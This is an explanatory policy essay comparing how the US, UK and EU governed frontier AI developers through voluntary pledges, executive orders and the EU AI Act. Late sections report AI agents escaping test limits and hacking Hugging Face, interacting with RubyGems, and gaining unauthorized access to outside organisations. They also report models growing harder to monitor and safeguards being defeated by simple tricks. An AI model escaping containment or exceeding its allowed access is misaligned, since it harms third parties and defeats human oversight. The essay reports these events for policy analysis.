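# Voluntary commitments or binding law: how the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and California chose on AI, 2023–2025

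## What the options were, and what the United States chose

Between 2023 and 2025, governments had to decide whether to ask the few companies building the most capable AI systems for voluntary commitments or bind them by law. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and California each chose a different mix of the two.

The systems at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their day. Nobody can tell what a model can do by reading its code, so most lawmakers used training compute as a proxy for capability. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. A developer knows this number roughly before training begins, because it has to pay for the chips, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Finding out what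 a model can do requires testing it, and one common method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously, for instance by coaxing it into helping with a weapon.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It rests on powers that existing law grants, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it stays in force until the legislature amends or repeals it or a court strikes it down.

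The same four questions apply to every case: who writes the rules, who checks that companies follow them, what happens to a company that does not, and who can undo the arrangement.

### The White House commitments

The United States began with voluntary commitments from companies. On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden brought the first seven signatories to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple signed in July 2024.

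The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text the companies agreed to, has eight promises under three headings. For safety, the companies would red-team their models, partly with independent experts, and would work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. The red-teaming had to consider biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, self-copying, and bias. For security, they would guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training produces, which in practice are the model) against outside thieves and disloyal staff, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. For trust, they would develop ways to mark AI-made sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

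The promises covered less than the publicity suggested. The accompanying fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes companies testing "their AI systems before their release". In the agreed text, promises that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. Most of the companies that signed in September were far from building such models, so this wording would have required very little of them. For these companies, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

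The companies intended to keep their July promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same expiry clause. The administration called the July pledges only a first step toward binding obligations. Congress has still not passed a statute to replace the pledges.

The pledges included no arrangement for checking that companies kept them. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the pledges called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. A company that broke its pledge risked embarrassment, and perhaps a consumer-protection case if it had misled its customers, but the pledge itself carried no penalty and any signatory could withdraw.

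In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, then looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator, agreed on about three quarters of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13%. The original seven companies averaged 69% and the September group 45%.

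The companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17% according to the paper's abstract and 22.9% according to its results section. The figures differ only because Palantir is among the eleven companies scoring zero in the text but has full marks in the results table. Either way, most signatories had published nothing that met the test. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-made content, is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

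These scores measure disclosure, but only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required companies to disclose anything. A company with strong security that publishes nothing about it gets a zero for it, though it may have good security reasons for keeping quiet, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The study also has no comparison group, so the scores cannot separate habits that the pledge created from habits the companies already had. For example, all 16 companies passed the indicator on reporting what their models can do, but software companies like to advertise that anyway. The firmer finding is that, a year and a half after the first companies signed, researchers working from company documents could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised.

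### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, Biden went beyond voluntary commitments by issuing Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Much of the 36-page order instructs agencies to write guidance, plans and reports, but Section 4.2 directs the Secretary of Commerce to impose requirements on private companies.

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Biden relied on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act. This Korean War law lets presidents steer industry for the national defense and, under section 705, collect information from companies. His order targeted "dual-use foundation models", roughly large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction,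 automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

That definition is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet. Until Commerce set better technical conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, so it covered much smaller models. The European Union later set its threshold for general-purpose models at 10^25. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second for AI training also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

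Developers above the line had to tell the government three things, on an ongoing basis:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the model had performed in red-teaming, and what they had done about the results.

The third item depended on testing guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any red-team results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 required a company to report poor results but did not stop it from releasing the model.

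Even this reporting requirement drew legal objections. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argued that Biden had stretched the Act beyond its text and history. Presidents have used it to secure the production of goods such as minerals, weapons parts, ventilators and vaccines, but AI was not in short supply. Mehra reasoned that because the power to demand information exists to help carry out the Act, a demand needs a real connection to defense supply, and worries about bias or irresponsible use do not provide one. Mehra also suspected that the reports would mainly serve to prepare future regulation. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise held that governing frontier models this way conflicts with the marginal role intended for that part of the Act.

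The wording of section 705 supports the other side, because it lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* calls the objections critics had made in public by then legally dubious, including the claim that the Act concerns production and not restriction. Commerce made the connection to defense itself, reasoning that arms makers and cybersecurity firms were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models were reliable and hard to sabotage. This answers much of Mehra's complaint, since the reporting duties dealt with weapons, hacking and theft, and the language about bias that Mehra quotes comes from elsewhere in the order. But the Institute also concedes that this use of section 705 was unusual. Earlier surveys under the section had each covered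 an industry at one point in time, while this one had no end date, and no court ever ruled on whether the Act allowed it.

The government learned something about these models, though the public record is thin. On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that the government had compelled developers to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results". The best evidence that companies responded is a proposed rule that Commerce published in the Federal Register (2024) that September. In it, Commerce said it had collected information through the survey and excused companies that had already answered in full from answering again.

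The proposed rule would have replaced this single round with quarterly reports. Companies would have declared any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months, then answered Commerce's detailed questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10^26 line. The rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), was still a proposal when AGORA collected its copy in November 2024, and Commerce never made it final. So the compulsory part of the order produced at least one round of answers. The Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense, and outsiders do not know which companies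 replied or what they disclosed.

The government's own testing of AI models was voluntary for the companies. In November 2023 the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and in August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The study by Wang and colleagues gave the two companies their point for information sharing because of these agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not cover every frontier company and did not provide for publishing results.

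### Revocation, and what replaced the order

President Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term, which removed the legal basis for the reporting duties. Three days later Trump signed a second order, which made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy and required agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and suspend or rescind any that hindered that goal. It placed no duties on developers. In June 2025 Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The 2023 pledges formally survived because no president had imposed them.

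For more than a year, the federal government had no general rule for frontier models. Trump returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). This time the concern was hacking. The order has the director of the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber ability and not on training compute. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier outline had allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a major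 developer can simply decline to take part.

The order also states that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The words "in this section" matter because another clause preserves every power that federal departments already hold under other laws.

Ten days later, on 12 June 2026, Commerce used one of those powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and, as the German broadcaster DW reported, Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut the models off for everybody that evening, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026). Presumably it did so because it had no quick way to sort its users by nationality.

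The government did not publish the directive or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that statute, Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a license for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had fairly often sent letters under this power to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but a ban covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. The company considered these weaknesses minor and common to other developers' models.

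The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in a post that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models and was withdrawing the controls (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). In the same period, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

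*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) describes the resulting arrangement as de facto licensing, and there is a good case for that name. A license is a permission that an official can withhold, and Anthropic could not put two finished products back on the market until an official relented. A company deciding whether to join the voluntary framework now has that episode in mind. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the suspension affects industry compliance.

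The administration, by contrast, describes the framework as voluntary, and it treated the Anthropic case as an export matter, about models reaching people who should not have them. Lutnick conceded that Anthropic had needed a license when he wrote that "a license is no longer required". Formally, the distinction still holds, because an export license is permission to supply foreigners, and Americans never needed the government's permission to use the models. In practice, Americans lost access along with everyone else.

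The directive also rests on a statute, but Congress did not write it to govern the release of AI models. A law written for that purpose would normally set a published standard and a way to contest a decision. Anthropic got a private letter, and Commerce could impose or lift the ban on its own judgment. The voluntary framework is hardly more open. When Conner wrote in October 2026, the administration had not released it, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

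## The United Kingdom: testing by agreement and a law that was postponed

The British government also began without a law for frontier models, and published its reasons for waiting. In March 2023 it issued a white paper, a formal statement of policy, that left AI to existing regulators. Each would apply five principles in its own field: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, which meant people could challenge a harmful decision. For example, the medicines regulator would keep dealing with medical software, and the financial regulator would keep dealing with automated lending.

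The white paper created no new regulator and did not legally require existing regulators to follow its principles, though ministers expected to add that requirement later. They worried mainly that early legislation would set the wrong rules and slow innovation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's response to its consultation on the white paper, argued that acting before the risks were properly understood would deprive Britain of some of AI's benefits and leave it unable to adapt to new dangers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the approach, which placed no obligations on them as developers.

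Regulation by sector works best for products with one purpose. A hospital, a bank and a school may all use the same general-purpose model, and none of their regulators is responsible for the model itself. The government set up a testing body to address this problem.

### A tester without powers

The government launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, at the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Leading developers also committed to sharing their most powerful models with governments for testing, though no law or penalty backed that commitment.

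When a developer agrees to a test, it gives AISI's staff access to the model, ideally before release. The staff ask the model about dangerous biology and chemistry, set it hacking and programming tasks in closed computer environments, and try to get around its safeguards. They report their findings to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before launch, and they publish some of the results. AISI cannot demand access to a model, order a fix or block a release.

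AISI was slow to gain access to unreleased models. Politico reported in April 2024 that, among the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had given it any. The next month AISI published its first results, on five models it did not name, and reported that simple tricks could defeat the safeguards on all of them. Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June. Later in 2024, AISI and the US AI Safety Institute jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published a report on each. In both reports, the institutes cautioned that they had tested with limited time and resources.

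By autumn 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical specialists. Its findings had become an important source for ministers, who told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) puts AISI's annual funding at £80 million, compared with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion.

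### The Seoul commitments and the Gemini complaint

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and others joined later. The commitments went further than those made at the White House the year before, because signatories had to say in advance what would make them stop developing or deploying a model.

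Each company promised to assess its models' risks before deployment and, where appropriate, during training. It would set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not. The company would publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It would also disclose how it was carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Finally, it would explain how outsiders such as governments were involved.

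Under the Seoul commitments, companies set their own thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had reached them. They also decided which outside evaluations were appropriate. The text mentions a company's home government as one possible evaluator, but for most frontier signatories that was the US government, so a company could keep the commitments without giving AISI anything.

The weakness of this arrangement became clear when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Google published a short safety document, called a model card, 22 days later, and a fuller one on 28 April that mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Google DeepMind, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing it of breaking its Seoul commitments. They argued that outsiders can judge the risks of a release only if safety information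 is published with the model. They asked Google to define "deployment" in its ordinary sense, commit to a timetable for safety reports, and say which government bodies and independent testers had examined each model, and when.

Google had said in the spring that the March release was experimental and that it would publish a model card once the model became generally available. In response to the letter, it told Time magazine that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by AISI and other outside testers.

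The parliamentarians have the stronger argument about the word "experimental". Google had opened the model to all users of its Gemini app within days of launch, and a risk to the public does not depend on what a company calls a release. Google's case is stronger on the wording of the commitments, which set no deadline for publishing test results. But its reply about AISI did not say whether the institute had tested the model before the public could use it, which was much of what the signatories wanted to know. Nobody was responsible for settling the dispute, and Google faced no penalty.

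### The bill that did not come

In its February 2024 response, the Conservative government kept its approach but said that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures. It set out a case for binding requirements on the few organizations developing the most capable general-purpose systems. It promised to legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", but gave no date or test for deciding when that would be.

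Labour seemed ready to move faster. In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, it promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, which set out its program of laws, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it listed no AI bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a law the following year would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

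The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which added at least another year to the delay. No bill followed, and in 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department. In September of that year, Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that it was still undecided where parts of the department would go.

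In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, then asked the government in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Three days later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described several such incidents in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). One had happened in a test that AISI itself ran with internet access on. AISI stopped the work, investigated and published the results. Narayan said that existing security measures and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, and he did not promise a law on frontier models. Later that month, in a letter to the chair of the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) said only that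 the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### Autumn 2026

AISI also lost access to a major model that September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. It was the first time the company had bypassed AISI, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The reason, which emerged two weeks later, was that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A US official said this was policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

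The Trump administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that American developers could again give AISI early access. The British government announced the same day that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. AISI's access had depended on the consent of both the companies and a foreign government.

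The announcement was part of a wider package, described in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Ministers would use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems, prepare for major incidents involving AI agents, and support techniques for verifying companies' claims about their models. They would also explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and look at how to identify and report near misses.

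Narayan told Parliament that day, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage their own risks. In a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but was still making a request of developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

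Five weeks later, a cross-party committee of MPs asked for powers to back up that request. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689, 2026) praises AISI as an internationally recognized center of expertise. But it concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

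The committee lists ten gaps. Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. It has no statutory power to obtain access to models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and too few controls on how developers train, contain and use models internally. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release or report incidents, and the government lacks powers to restrict or halt a deployment. The remaining gaps concern irreversible releases, such as models whose weights anyone can download, and weak provision for liability and whistleblowers. The committee's proposed remedies include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

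The October package touched on some of this, mainly incident reporting and verification, where ministers had promised to explore options or provide details later. It included no general right of access to models and no power to stop a release, the gaps that the Mythos 5.1 episode and the Gemini dispute had exposed.

Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so a formal reply is due in January 2027. Burnham indicated the government's thinking on 30 November in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), calling for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they managed risks. He hopes to secure it through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and in the meantime offered companies AISI's help with evaluating their models. AISI had just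 warned the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times's *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was more direct on 6 December, rejecting a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. In *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026), his main argument is that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed a law. By contrast, Business Quarter reports that the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had just called for independent evaluation to become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

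There is a good case for keeping AISI a trusted tester. A company that hands over an unreleased model exposes trade secrets and possibly embarrassing faults, so it will probably share more readily if the tester cannot fine it or delay its launch. Most leading developers are American or Chinese and can keep their models out of Britain, and the committee acknowledges that they are beyond British jurisdiction. Constantin notes that officials fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. A British law might not have helped with Mythos 5.1 either. Anthropic had offered that model only to a set of American organizations, so a rule requiring tests before sale in Britain would not have applied.

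But AISI lost access to that model even though Britain had no such law, so staying a friendly tester did not protect its access. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and most developers want British customers. Parliament could also give the legal powers to a separate regulator and leave AISI to do the science, although this would not remove the officials' fear. The EU's AI Office already has a legal power to demand access to models, so how companies behave there is some evidence of whether they would leave.

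The government may want some powers of its own. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in October that ministers had proposed a new clause for the cyber bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This power would fit Reynolds's position, because ministers could use it in selected cases without requiring every developer to submit every model. The prime minister's office did not mention the power in its summary of the bill on 30 November.

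## The European Union: the AI Act and its rules for the largest models

The European Union chose binding law. Its AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. It covers any company that puts AI on the EU market, including American and Chinese ones.

Most of the Act sorts AI by what people use it for. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people's social behavior in ways that lead to unfair treatment. It classes others as high-risk, including screening job applicants and assessing credit. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Chatbot makers must ensure that people know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. The Act adds almost no duties for other uses, such as spam filtering.

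General-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and be built into many products, fit this scheme as badly as they fit Britain's regulation by sector. The Act has separate rules for them, and those rules nearly prevented it from passing.

### The dispute of November 2023

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to place legal duties on the makers of such models. The Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents national governments. By late October 2023, negotiators were close to a deal with heavier duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy objected, and a meeting on 10 November broke down.

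In a joint paper later that month, the three governments called instead for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards and face no penalties at first, though the EU could add some later if they kept breaking the code.

They mainly argued that the danger lies in how people use a model, and the Act already regulated uses. They also thought the technology was too new for fixed rules. And they were thinking of national companies. France had Mistral AI, which was only a few months old, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Both were far smaller than their American rivals and less able to afford compliance.

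The Parliament's negotiators replied that a company building a product on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or repair the model. If the law regulated only uses, a small European firm could be held responsible for faults that only the developer could fix. The negotiators also saw little value in a code without penalties.

The Parliament and the national governments reached a deal late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. The Parliament got legal duties backed by fines, while the governments got a high threshold for the heaviest duties, lighter paperwork for openly released models, and codes of practice that companies could use to show compliance. The deal kept the codes, but a company that ignored them would still have to comply with the law. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

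### What developers must do

Article 53 places four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

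Systemic risk means, roughly, large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because it has very many users or acts with unusual autonomy. It can adjust the threshold without a new statute if the Parliament and Council do not object.

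Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The notice may therefore be due before training ends.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four more duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from developing the model;
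- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attackers.

Companies had already promised much of this at the White House and in Seoul. Under the Act, the AI Office can demand evidence that they are doing it and fine them if they are not. The office does not license models, and providers do not need approval before releasing one.

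### An optional code for compulsory duties

The duties in Article 55 are broad, so companies could reasonably disagree about how much testing or security is enough. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice, detailed documents that companies may sign to show they meet the duties. Independent experts drafted the first code for general-purpose models, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

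The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for those whose models pose systemic risk. Signatories to the safety chapter must define in advance which risks they would not accept, send the AI Office a report on each model, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. They must submit an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

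Signing is optional because the code is only one way to prove compliance. A company that does not sign has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 and must show by other means that it meets them, which may be more work. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission has promised to place more trust in signatories, while other companies can expect more requests for information and more detailed ones.

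Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). So did Aleph Alpha, which France and Germany had wanted to shield along with Mistral. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, complaining that the copyright rules overreached and that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation.

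Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also predicted that it would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that build on them. The complaint about scope has some basis, since the code is much more specific than Article 55, which does not mention independent evaluators. But any company that objects to the code, including Meta, is free to comply with the Act by another method. Meta had still not signed when enforcement began a year later.

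### Enforcement begins

The duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before the first date have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm WSGR notes. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, according to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025). The AI Office also held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. It still prefers to start with these and use its formal powers only when dialogue is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

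Those powers go well beyond AISI's testing, which depends on companies' consent. The AI Office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can order a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Christoph points out that a provider may also offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make those commitments legally binding.

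The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure is the higher amount only for providers with turnover below €500 million. For a provider with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

These powers are limited. The law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the Commission generally has no direct power under the Act to interview staff or inspect premises, though it does have such powers under the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Office is also small for the job. Soares reported in July 2026 that it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget.

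Political pressure could also weaken enforcement, because most of the largest providers are American. In summer 2026, when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences.

### The first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers within a month. It sent formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. That date fits with what Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv two days later, when she said the requests had gone out that week. Some reports give the date as 1 September, when the Commission discussed the requests publicly.

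Reports also differ on which companies received which questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives the Commission's figure of more than 30 companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) applies that figure to all the requests. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* applies it to questions about copyright, which went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal inquiries. Virkkunen said the safety questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission was already in close contact with others. Most of the 30 or so companies therefore probably had to answer only about copyright and training data.

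The safety questions covered how companies stop people or an AI from stealing a model, what access outside evaluators have to models, and how developers monitor use after release. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and risks a fine if it does not answer that either.

OpenAI faced questions about its agents' hack of Hugging Face in July. Anthropic faced questions about cybersecurity tests in which its models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, which it disclosed soon after the hack. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarized in Constantin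 (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission has not announced a finding that either company broke the law.

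Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. This happened during the year when OpenAI had to report such incidents but the Commission could not fine it.

### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

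Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the hacking incidents, which happened during tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces his further remarks that lawmakers had never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to say a company had put such an agent into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market.

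The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that providers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". An unnamed official gave Euronews a narrower reading, in which the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

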